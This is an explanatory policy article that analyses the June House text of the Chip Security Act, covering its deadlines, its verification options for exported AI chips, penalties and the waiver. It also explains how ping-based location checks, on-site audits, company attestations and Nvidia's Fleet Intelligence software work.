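Suppose the president signed the defense bill on December 31, 2026, with the June text in it. The deadlines would fall as follows.

| Date | Time since enactment | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Same day | Commerce starts its assessment |
| July 29, 2027 | 210 days | Report to Congress |
| September 27, 2027 | 270 days | Proposed rule |
| December 31, 2027 | One year | Final rule and the requirement itself |
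| December 31, 2028 | Two years | First review of possible improvements |
| December 31, 2029, 2030 and 2031 | Three to five years | Three further reviews |

Under Cotton's original text, the requirement would have been due on June 29, 2027, a month before Commerce's first report is due under the new text. If Commerce finished its first review on the last permitted day, it would have until December 31, 2030 to require any improvements the review recommended. Rehman thinks this is far too slow, given how fast AI is advancing, but points out that these dates are deadlines. Commerce could issue its rule in the summer of 2027.

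It is unclear whether the bill would cover chips that leave the United States before the rule takes effect. Cotton's text required a location check "before" export, so it clearly applied to new shipments. The June text drops that word and covers any chip "that is exported". Commerce might read this as including chips already abroad, or might apply the rule only to later shipments. On the narrower reading, a server shipped to Malaysia in October 2027 would need no check until someone moved or resold it, which would give buyers with bad intentions a good reason to order early.

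### From "location" to "diversion"

One effect of the change from location verification to reliable verification of diversion is that verification no longer has to rely on the chip itself. Cotton wanted Commerce to require every chip to be "outfitted" with a mechanism. In the later texts, the mechanism only has to "secure" the chip, so it can be a person who visits the data center and counts the servers.

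The June text also changes what the check must establish, from where the chip is, as in the original bill, to whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The amendment defines this as any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

If a company has permission to install servers in Kuala Lumpur and they turn up in Bangkok, they would fail a location check. They would fail a check for diversion to a destination of concern only if Commerce had put Thailand on its list. If the servers stay in Kuala Lumpur but the owner hands them to a Chinese company's local subsidiary, the June text's main requirement doesn't cover the transfer, because the chips haven't gone to a destination of concern. Cotton's bill would have required a license holder who learned of the transfer to report it, because the chips had gone to a different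 user. Both moves might still break other export rules, but the check for diversion to a destination of concern would not be designed to catch them.

There is a decent argument for checking only that a chip is not in China, since that is easier to show than which building it is in, and China is the destination that most worries Congress. The weakness is that smugglers tend to move chips in stages. This narrower check would miss a chip diverted to Bangkok, when there might still be time to stop it from reaching China.

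The amendment does not define "reliable." Commerce would have to decide how accurate a check must be, how often checks must happen, and whether they must cover every chip or only a sample.

### The mechanisms that count

The June text gives four kinds of chip security mechanism:

- *Inspections.* Someone carries out "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the place where the government approved the chips to go.
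- *Company attestations.* A company signs a statement, at intervals, that it can account for all of its covered chips. This can be a company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another organization that Commerce considers reliable.
- *Ping-based verification.* A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, times how long the chip takes to reply to a message, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be.
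- *Other methods or combinations of methods.* Commerce may accept anything that it decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

The bill joins the methods on its list with "or," so Commerce can choose any one of them. It could comply without any chip responding to a ping, or it could require two or three methods together for risky buyers. The bill is therefore more an order to Commerce to choose some way of checking than the mandate for tracking technology that both supporters and opponents tend to describe.

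Company attestations come with the most conditions. Commerce has to determine that the American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal is worthwhile because a chip sent out for repair or written off as scrap is easy to lose.

These conditions would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia, but not a server maker that has no further involvement with its machines after selling them. The list allows attestations from any organization that Commerce considers reliable, wherever it is headquartered, but the conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would presumably hold a foreign company to the same standard, though the amendment doesn't require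 it to.

The department may also vary the requirements by region and by party, based on national security, foreign policy and its own estimate of the risk of diversion. It might, for example, accept an attestation from an American cloud company in Frankfurt but demand both pings and surprise inspections from a new trading company in Singapore. This is probably the most practical feature of the later text, because Cotton's version would have put the same burden on both companies, though almost all of the risk lies with the second. But much will depend on who gets the easier treatment. Since "foreign policy objectives" are a permitted reason, a friendly government could ask for light checks as part of a trade deal, even if its ports were a known route to China.

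### Reports when a check fails

Cotton's bill required a license holder to report only when it had positive evidence that something was wrong. The later texts reversed this. Under the committee's version, the final rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, including when the chip did not respond.

Companies would get a reasonable time to investigate the problem or repair the mechanism before having to report it. They need this time because chips can stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or a broken network card. Much of the rule's strength would depend on how long companies get. Allowing two weeks would give a smuggler a two-week head start, and a report made after six months would have little practical use.

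In the June text, the final rule "may" include this requirement. Huizenga also left out Cotton's separate duty to report credible evidence of diversion, so Commerce could issue a final rule that requires no reporting at all. A seller might then run a check, learn that 500 servers had stopped responding, and have no obligation under this bill to tell anyone. That would defeat much of the purpose, and Commerce seems unlikely to go so far. The amendment's description of the proposed rule still refers to "the procedures for submission of such notifications", as though reports were certain to exist.

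### The government's record of chips

The bill would let Commerce keep a record of covered chips, including the location and current user of each one, and verify for itself where an exported chip is and who owns it. Both powers have been in the bill since May 2025 and have always been optional. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and could help governments check compliance with a future AI treaty.

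The June text expands the group of people Commerce can ask for information. Cotton's version covered only those with a license or other authorization, which might have missed sellers who shipped chips to countries for which they needed no license. The June text covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting a chip that is going abroad, or in its licensed transfer. Commerce could question Nvidia, a server maker in Taiwan, a freight company and the security firm at the data center, and compare their answers, making it harder to keep up a forged lease or a false end user.

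The bill would apply two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to its requirements. One protects much of the information that companies give the government under export control law from public disclosure, so competitors could not get a list of where Nvidia's customers keep their chips just by requesting it. The other exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal rules in court, so a chip company would have fewer ways to fight the final rule than a power company has to fight an environmental rule.

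### Penalties

Under the June text, breaking any of the bill's provisions, or any rule or license issued under it, counts as a violation of the 2018 act, and that act's penalties apply. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines don't require proof of intent and can reach $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $10.8 million order like Alan Hao Hsu's first purchase in Operation Gatekeeper, the civil fine could be as much as $21.6 million. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which for a server maker might be worse than the fine.

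A smuggler who diverts chips to China already faces these penalties. The bill would mainly extend them to conduct that is currently legal, such as shipping a chip without the required mechanism or refusing to give Commerce information for its record. That would put more pressure on established companies in the supply chain, which have more to lose, than on smugglers.

### The competitiveness waiver

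The June text lets the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, waive any of the bill's requirements. The waiver is meant to address foreign competition. If Huawei, for instance, could sell comparable chips in Malaysia without checks, buyers might switch, and the United States would lose the sale and the chance to know where the chips were. Commerce therefore has to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are.

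The Secretary must reach three conclusions before granting a waiver:

- The mechanisms place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.
- Requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests.
- The government's other export control powers have not done enough about the volume of foreign chips that escape these requirements.

All three conditions have to hold, so lost sales alone would not justify a waiver. The department must send Congress a written notice with a "detailed quantitative analysis" of its reasons at least 30 days before granting a waiver.

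Under the earlier texts, from July and August 2025, Commerce could waive the requirements on seven days' notice, but only if it had first issued a Foreign Direct Product Rule for competing foreign chips and that rule had failed. The new version gives Congress more notice and no longer requires that particular rule.

The 30 days only give Congress advance notice. Congress doesn't have to approve the waiver and could stop it only by passing a new law, which the president might veto. The waiver also has no expiry date. Since Commerce makes the findings itself and the usual way to challenge them in court is mostly unavailable, the main constraint would be political. If Commerce published a weak analysis, it would have to defend it to the committees that wrote the bill.

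### Exempt products and companies

The bill applies to chips and computers under the same main classifications as before, 3A090 and 4A090, plus related ".z" entries. The June text then takes several things out:

- products that nobody designed or marketed for use in data centers
- central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software
- chips whose main job is to route traffic across a network

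The first exclusion leaves out most gaming hardware, including some that the export controls cover. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card powerful enough to need a license for export to China, would probably not need a chip security mechanism. Smugglers could use such cards for AI, though the cards are a poor substitute for data center chips for training the largest models. Commerce would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data center products.

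Companies that make chips to someone else's design are also exempt from the requirements about mechanisms. This exemption covers TSMC when it makes chips for Nvidia, but not Nvidia, the designer. The July 2025 draft would have exempted manufacturers from "any requirements" of the bill. The June wording is narrower, and Commerce may demand information from anyone involved in a chip's "manufacture", so TSMC could still have to provide it.

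Chips inside the United States are exempt too. This makes political sense, since few members of Congress would want the government to track American companies' computers. But it means the bill would not cover the scheme at the center of Operation Gatekeeper. On paper, Hsu's first order never left the country, so Lenovo could have filled it without any mechanism under this bill, and Hsu was very unlikely to add one himself. The bill would have helped in that case only if Nvidia had found it simpler to put the same software on every chip it sold, wherever the customer was.

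### Kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes

The June text also addresses the fear that the government might use the bill to take control of chips or force their designers to rebuild them. One clause names kill switches and geofencing (which makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area), and also covers anything else that might hinder a chip's functions or "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. A separate clause covers location verification that would require physical changes to the hardware. The 2025 drafts referred more broadly to any "hardware-based" location verification, so the newer wording leaves more room for methods that rely on security features already in the chip.

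These clauses do not forbid Commerce to require backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require such things, which means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require them. A ban would need a sentence such as "The Secretary may not require a kill switch", and the amendment has no sentence like it. Supporters sometimes describe the clauses as a ban anyway. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes the clause in *The Chip Security Act* to argue that the bill "explicitly forbids" all three, in answer to Nvidia, which has campaigned against them.

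How much this matters depends on Commerce's other powers. The main requirement is to verify whether chips have been diverted, which a kill switch does not do, so Commerce would struggle to justify one on that basis. The later reviews are broader, covering any method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and a chip that cannot run in China would certainly do that. If Commerce tried to require such a chip, the industry would argue that Congress had shown it did not want one, and the department would answer that Congress had only declined to require it. The bill also leaves Commerce's existing powers under the 2018 act untouched, including its power to attach conditions to licenses.

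The exemption for chips in the United States uses the same "construed to direct" wording as the limit on kill switches. But the main requirement reinforces the exemption, because it applies only to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The limit on kill switches has no similar support elsewhere in the bill. Congress could make that limit an actual prohibition by changing a few words before the defense bill is final.

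## Locating a chip by timing its replies

Inspections and company attestations rely on what a person has seen or signed. Ping-based verification, the other method that the June text names, uses evidence from the chip itself. A signal takes time to travel, so a chip that replies quickly must be near the sender. The reply time gives only a rough distance, but that can be enough to show that a chip is not in China, because most of the places where American companies sell AI chips are far away from it.

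### Challenge and reply

In ordinary networking, a ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see whether it responds and how quickly. Any computer can answer an ordinary ping, so the version for AI chips adds cryptography. Each chip holds a secret key, a long number stored in a protected part of the hardware. The landmark server has the matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them. A check then has four steps:

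1. The server generates a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. If it is valid, the server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

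The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and the chip can't start signing until the challenge reaches it. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock because the server does all the timing.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne. The report found that existing Nvidia and AMD chips have security modules that could probably do the signing after a firmware update. An undated technical proposal with the same title, which draws on interviews with seven professors, adds that most AI chips can't run the whole exchange on their own, so a general-purpose processor in the same server has to pass the messages along. That processor must not be able to copy the AI chip's key or sign in its place.

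### From milliseconds to kilometers

Suppose the chip is at distance *d* from the server. The challenge travels at least *d* to reach the chip, and the reply travels at least *d* to get back. If signals move no faster than speed *v*, the round trip takes at least 2*d*/*v*. The measured time *t* can't be shorter than that, so:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 kilometers.

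| Round trip | Greatest distance at fiber speed | Greatest distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 30 km | 45 km |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

The formula gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. A slow network, a detour or a busy chip adds time, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. If the server uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip can't seem nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than that. The speed of light in fiber is slightly less reliable because radio signals travel faster than light does through glass.

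### A chip in southern Malaysia

Suppose a company has a license to install a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore sends a challenge and gets a valid reply in 2 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in fiber can travel about 200 kilometers each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A signal would need 26 milliseconds to get there and back through a straight fiber, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that answers a request from Singapore within 17 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen, as long as the reply really came from the chip.

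However, the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor, because the 200-kilometer circle also includes all of Singapore and several Indonesian islands. The company could have moved the chip to any of these places without failing the check. That would matter more under Senator Cotton's original bill than under the June text, which checks more narrowly for diversion.

The 2 milliseconds also include the time the chip took to sign. If signing took 1 millisecond, the signal spent only 1 millisecond traveling and the chip is within 100 kilometers, but the server can subtract the signing time only if the minimum signing time is known. Otherwise, each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometers to the limit. The undated proposal would reduce such delays by setting up a secure connection first and timing the pings afterward.

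### What real networks do to the numbers

IAPS tried the calculation on real ping times between data centers. In its example, a Japanese company buys a chip for a site in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Signals between the two cities took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which at the speed of light in fiber puts the chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka. No part of China is that close, so the chip passes the location check.

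In the second case, the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers from Osaka. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance, so the timing no longer rules out China but doesn't show that the chip is there.

Both limits are well above the true distances. Tokyo is about 400 kilometers from Osaka, less than half the limit, and Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometers away, less than a third of its limit. Data seldom takes the shortest route, because network companies send it along cables they own or have agreements to use, and it also waits at busy junctions on the way. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might go through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometers instead of 7,500.

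The extra time can outweigh the effect of distance. In the figures IAPS used, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A long delay is therefore very weak evidence of where a chip is, though a short one can be strong evidence.

If the calculation used vacuum speed instead of fiber speed, the Tokyo chip's limit would grow from 933 to 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai, and a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the check. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought the vacuum calculation might fail to clear correctly located chips in more than half of cases. Fiber speed is the more usable assumption, at least for a first check. A regulator could save the vacuum calculation for cases where it suspects a sophisticated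 opponent.

Some of the noise is easy to reduce by timing several replies and keeping the shortest time, since delays can only add time. The undated proposal would have each landmark send about 20 pings in a row for this purpose. This helps with brief congestion, but not if the only available route is long.

### Using several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could narrow down the location of the chip in Johor. If it got a reply in 3.2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 320 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur. That would rule out the Indonesian island of Batam but not central Singapore, which is about 316 kilometers away.

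Even this result would need an unusually direct connection. Johor's main city is about 290 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the reply must take at least 2.9 milliseconds. On an ordinary network it could easily take 6 milliseconds, and the second circle would then contain almost everything in the first and barely narrow down the chip's location.

Most designs get a tighter limit by replacing the physical maximum with an estimate. The landmarks are at known locations, so they can ping one another and record how long signals take to cover each distance. The undated proposal would use these measurements to draw a curve that lies above about 95% of the true distances. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds and the curve shows that signals in that region rarely get farther than 600 kilometers in that time, the server can use 600 kilometers as the limit instead of 1,000.

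*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which uses past measurements from each landmark to map how likely the chip is to be in each place. Combining the maps shows the most likely area.

These estimates give smaller areas but are less certain. Physics guarantees the maximum, whereas the curve is wrong about one time in 20 by design, and more often if the network changes after the landmarks took their measurements. An estimate also assumes the chip's connection is typical of the region. A sensible system would use the physical maximum to clear chips wherever it can, and use estimates to decide which of the others to look at first.

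### A site near the border

Timing is less useful for telling a chip at its licensed site from a smuggled one when that site is close to China. Take a hypothetical data center in northern Vietnam, 30 kilometers from the Chinese border, with a landmark server next to it. If signals travel at fiber speed, the reply has to arrive within 0.3 milliseconds to rule out China. Signing the reply and passing it through a few pieces of network equipment could easily take that long, and the chip would then fail the check even though it was at its licensed site.

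Moving the landmark doesn't help, because no location is more than 30 kilometers farther from China than from the chip. The chip's reply therefore never has more than 0.3 milliseconds to spare. Using more landmarks improves the chance that one of them has a direct enough connection, but it can't raise that limit. The chip in Johor is nearly 2,000 kilometers from the closest part of China, so its reply can have more than 19 milliseconds to spare.

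Some important markets fall between these two cases. Taiwan is about 130 kilometers from mainland China at the narrowest point of the strait, which leaves a chip on that coast about 1.3 milliseconds to reply. IAPS also mentions Gdansk in Poland, roughly 100 kilometers from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Russia is under a US arms embargo, so it would also count as a destination of concern. Checks in these markets would be possible but would need landmarks in or near each city and good connections to them.

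The undated proposal recommends placing landmarks more densely near such borders, particularly in Taiwan and South Korea, and suggests adding secure satellite positioning for the most difficult sites. An inspector could also visit. This might not require many visits, because few data centers with large numbers of AI chips are right next to a Chinese border.

### How accurate the method is

IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. Ma and colleagues (2023), whose work IAPS cites, achieved a median error below 10 kilometers with excellent landmark coverage.

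The undated proposal relies on two other experiments. Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks. Sheng and colleagues (2024) got similar precision in the United States using 450. Both teams located ordinary internet-connected computers in regions with good networks. Locating machines would be harder in Southeast Asia, where much of the known smuggling has happened, because the region has more sea to cross and fewer direct routes.

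Supporters of the bill use similar numbers. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles in *The Chip Security Act a Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles. Sixty miles is 97 kilometers, so FAI's figure may well come from the same research.

FAI concludes that a median error of 60 miles is precise enough to identify a chip's country with near-perfect accuracy. That is a fair conclusion for a chip in Frankfurt, but not for one near a border. If a site is about 20 miles from a border, even a typical error could place the chip in the wrong country. Half of the errors are larger than 60 miles, and the median doesn't show how much larger.

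*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most recent assessment. It puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from the website Tech Times. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so a result that good would need a landmark very close to the chip and almost no unexplained delay. It still couldn't reliably tell two data centers in the same city apart.

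None of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports at least one demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which it describes as "rudimentary" but successful, and gives no accuracy figure. The demonstration is some evidence against the chip industry's claim that the bill's tracking requirements are "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software also uses communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). There has not yet been a public test on a large number of AI chips, in the countries that matter, with published error rates.

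### How many landmarks, and at what cost

A landmark can be an ordinary server, as long as it is secure and has a fast connection. The number of landmarks needed depends on the purpose of the check. IAPS thought several dozen at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. Africa, Australia, the Americas and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are so far from China and Russia. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each major city or small region might need its own.

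In 2024 IAPS estimated that a server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though it called these figures "extremely tentative". At the middle of those ranges, 50 servers would cost about $750,000 over three years, which fits its overall estimate of less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years.

Later estimates are much higher. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. That range matches another IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. So the increase comes from assuming more landmarks and a higher cost for each.

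Even at the top of that range, the network would cost little compared with the trade it would monitor. Alan Hao Hsu's first order in the Gatekeeper case cost nearly as much as a year of the largest version would. Renting servers may save money by avoiding the need to build a separate network. Transformer reported that the H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud. But the undated proposal warns against data centers that send traffic through a cloud company's private network first, since this can add delay. These estimates also leave out the cost of staff to investigate failed checks, which could exceed the cost of the servers.

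CSET's researchers ran more than 10 million simulated scenarios, with varying assumptions, to estimate how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would each detect per dollar. Inspections didn't beat pings in any scenario, Feldgoise told CSET's newsletter in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). This is plausible because another ping costs almost nothing, while each inspection needs a person and often a flight. But a simulation can't show how well pings would work against real smugglers. Feldgoise also said the method has "serious limitations" and that inspections would still be useful for following up.

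### Why not use satellite positioning?

GPS is far more precise than timing a chip's replies. It can locate a phone outdoors to within a few meters, so it seems the obvious way to track a chip.

One problem with GPS is that a receiver inside a data center would often get no signal. GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and the building is full of metal and electrical noise. An antenna on the roof would solve this, but someone would have to install and connect it, and it would show the antenna's location rather than the chip's.

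The bigger problem with GPS is that the reported location can be faked. A receiver works out its own position from signals it picks up, but civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, and a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course with false signals that its instruments did not detect. The researchers had the owner's permission. A smuggler wouldn't need permission, because they would own the building housing the chip, and they would have plenty of time. With ping-based verification, the server works out the distance from its own clock, so it doesn't rely on the chip to report a location.

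Newer satellite signals are harder to fake. Europe's Galileo system has a service that authenticates its messages, and the undated proposal would use it for sites near borders. The service would supplement timing rather than replace it, because it still needs an antenna and the owner's cooperation.

An internet address is even weaker evidence of a chip's location. Websites use these addresses to guess a visitor's country, and millions of people get around this every day to watch foreign television.

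### What the method depends on

The timing shows how far away the holder of the key is, so it locates the chip only if the chip has the only copy of the key. In 2026, Tee and Happel warned in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A company that has bought the chip has full physical access to it.

One proposal is to identify each chip by small physical differences that distinguish it from others of the same model, which are harder to copy than a number. This method recognized chips correctly up to 100% of the time, but only in small tests. It would have to work on hundreds of thousands of chips, including old and overheated ones, before it could replace keys. For now, extracting a key probably takes enough skill and effort to deter many smugglers. The most important question is whether someone who had extracted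 one key could then cheaply extract thousands more from other chips.

The firmware that handles the key also has to be the version the designer wrote. Chips can check the designer's signature before loading new firmware, and some can block a return to older versions with known flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how governments could check each other's compliance with a treaty. It rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but fairly imprecise, and judges that the H100's protection against old firmware is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be needed. Treaty verification has to work against governments, which is a higher standard than catching a trading company, but some buyers of smuggled chips may have a government's help.

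The landmarks have to be secure too, since a compromised server could report false times. The undated proposal would have landmarks sign and share their measurements, so that a few bad results would stand out. This is another reason to have more landmarks than the geometry requires.

Finally, the chip has to answer, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't do so in a port or a warehouse. Data centers also normally block unexpected messages from outside. Their owners would have to let the challenges through, so the method works only if owners face consequences for refusing.

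### Missing replies and false alarms

A missing reply doesn't show where a chip is. The chip might be in China, but it might also be where it should be, with its replies blocked because a technician changed a firewall setting. Or the owner might have scrapped the chip and forgotten to report it.

| Result | What it shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A fast, valid reply | The key is close to the landmark | A copied key, or a different user in the same area |
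| A slow, valid reply | The key is in use somewhere | The licensed site with a poor connection, or another country |
| No reply | The check failed | Theft, smuggling, a power cut, a fault or a chip in storage |

Investigators can learn much more from a failed check if the chip has answered earlier ones. If a chip answered from near Singapore every day until March 3 and then stopped, investigators know roughly when something happened and which shipping records to look at. If its replies took 2 milliseconds for a year and now take 30, either the chip has moved or its connection has changed, and the data center's operator should be able to say which.

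Innocent failures would be common in a large system. Suppose landmarks check 100,000 chips and 1% fail for innocent reasons, producing 1,000 false alerts. If smugglers have also diverted 200 of the chips, and all of those fail, five out of six of the roughly 1,200 alerts would be false. With weekly checks and the same failure rate, there would be 52,000 false alerts a year. BIS has far too few officers abroad to investigate them individually.

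Repeating the check would remove many of these false alarms. If failures were random, only 10 of the 100,000 chips would fail innocently twice in a row, and probably none would fail three times. But real faults persist. A wrong firewall setting will block the second check as well as the first, and it may do so for every chip in the building. The undated proposal would compare results over hours or days and flag only chips with a consistent pattern. This would avoid false alarms from passing congestion, but not from a fault that takes a month to repair.

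It would therefore make sense to sort alerts by site and owner before anyone investigates. A thousand failures might come from one data center with a cut cable and a few dozen scattered faults, and a phone call to the owner could explain most of them. The later versions of the bill leave companies time for this. A case deserves a visit when all of a buyer's chips stop replying within a few days, other customers in the same building have no trouble, and the owner can't get any of the chips to reply.

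## Inspections, attestations and Nvidia's tracking software

Timing a chip's reply can show that the chip is close to a landmark server, but not what happened to a chip that doesn't respond. Somebody also has to compare the chips that do respond with the list of chips the buyer received. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce rely on older ways of accounting for chips, such as visits by auditors and signed statements from the companies that run the chips. Nvidia has its own method, a program called Fleet Intelligence that reports on a data center's chips over the internet.

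"Attestation" here means either a company's signed statement that it can account for its chips or a chip's use of a secret key to sign data about its own identity and firmware.

### On-site audits

The U.S. House amendment from June would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories", but it does not specify who would carry them out, how often, or who would pay. The auditor could be a BIS officer, an employee of the seller or a hired firm. "Inventories" might even include a count by the data center's own staff, which would be little better than taking the owner's word.

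An auditor starts with the seller's list of serial numbers, finds the matching servers and ideally switches them on to read the chips' identification numbers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do this. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, one command lists a server's GPUs and their identification numbers, and the program can save its readings to a file at a site with no network connection. Auditors would need to bring their own copy of the software, since the owner could have altered the one on the server. The audit would produce a dated record of which machines were present and working.

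Auditors can catch large-scale diversion by testing a small random sample of servers, but catching small-scale diversion takes a much larger sample. Suppose a site should hold 1,000 servers and the owner has replaced 100 of them with dummies. An auditor who picks 30 at random and switches them on has about a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the owner replaced only 10, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would have to test about 260 servers to raise it to 95%.

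The less often auditors visit, the later they discover that chips have been moved. If they visit once a year and the owner moves the chips on a random day, they will find out six months later on average. Quarterly visits would cut the average delay to about six weeks, at four times the cost. As a hypothetical example, if each visit cost $15,000 in staff time and travel, quarterly visits to 200 sites would cost $12 million a year, which is close to the highest estimate for running an entire network of landmark servers.

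Audits can also fail because of the auditor. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used a "friendly" auditor as well as thousands of dummy servers. It therefore matters who chooses and pays the auditor, and how much warning the owner gets. An owner with two sites could also truck the same servers from one to the other between visits. Auditors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or by recording the chips' electronic identities and looking for duplicates.

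US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, which avoids the need for a visit. But resellers in Asia reportedly remove the trackers before sending the hardware on, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

### Company attestations

A company attestation doesn't require a visit from an outside inspector. It is cheap for a large cloud company, which already keeps the necessary records. Its customers pay by the hour, so a server that stops working costs it money, and its own systems would show within minutes that 500 servers had gone offline. The extra expense is mostly for lawyers and for staff to check the records before somebody signs. A company that sells servers and has no access to them afterward would have to build a monitoring system from scratch to make the same attestation.

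The June text favors operators headquartered in the United States if they keep continuous control of their chips. An operator with continuous control rents out computing time without handing over the hardware, so its customers have no chips to smuggle. If an American company lies, US authorities can seize its records, prosecute its managers and fine it without asking another government for help. Such a company also has a lot to lose, because BIS could stop it from exporting chips to its own data centers abroad.

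A headquarters address is only a rough guide to reliability. A Japanese cloud company with controls as good as an American company's would still have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable. The amendment refers to where a company has its headquarters, not who owns it, so a Chinese-owned company based in California might qualify. BIS's licensing rules avoid this problem by also taking the ultimate parent into account. Commerce could refuse to accept the Californian company's control as secure, and would probably have to, given that CBS News found Chinese-owned companies in the United States passing on Nvidia chips to Southeast Asia.

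The condition about repairs also has a gap. It applies "to the extent" that the American company or its subsidiaries carry out or directly supervise the repair. Read literally, it might not cover a chip that the company sends to an independent workshop.

A company attestation can be false even when the person signing it is honest. Super Micro, an American company with its own compliance staff, says that its co-founder and two others deceived it. The amendment requires that the company "verifiably certifies" its control, which suggests that somebody should be able to check, but it gives no procedure for checking. Commerce would have to decide what evidence should accompany the signature.

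### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence uses a small program, called the agent, that runs on each of the customer's servers and sends reports to a service that Nvidia hosts, according to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence largely for maintenance. A company with 10,000 chips can use the service's dashboard to see which ones are overheating, running slowly or about to fail.

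To enroll a server, the operator creates a token (a temporary password) on Nvidia's website, installs the agent and runs a command that registers the machine. The server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. From then on, the agent reports the chips' temperature, power use, workload and errors, along with details of the server's processor, memory, disks and network. It can read this information but can't change how the server works. Nvidia (2026) released the agent's source code under an open license, so customers can check what it collects.

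By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates its inventory of the hardware every hour and has the chips attest every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide. No auditor could check nearly as often. If somebody unplugged a rack one morning, the dashboard would show the loss that same morning.

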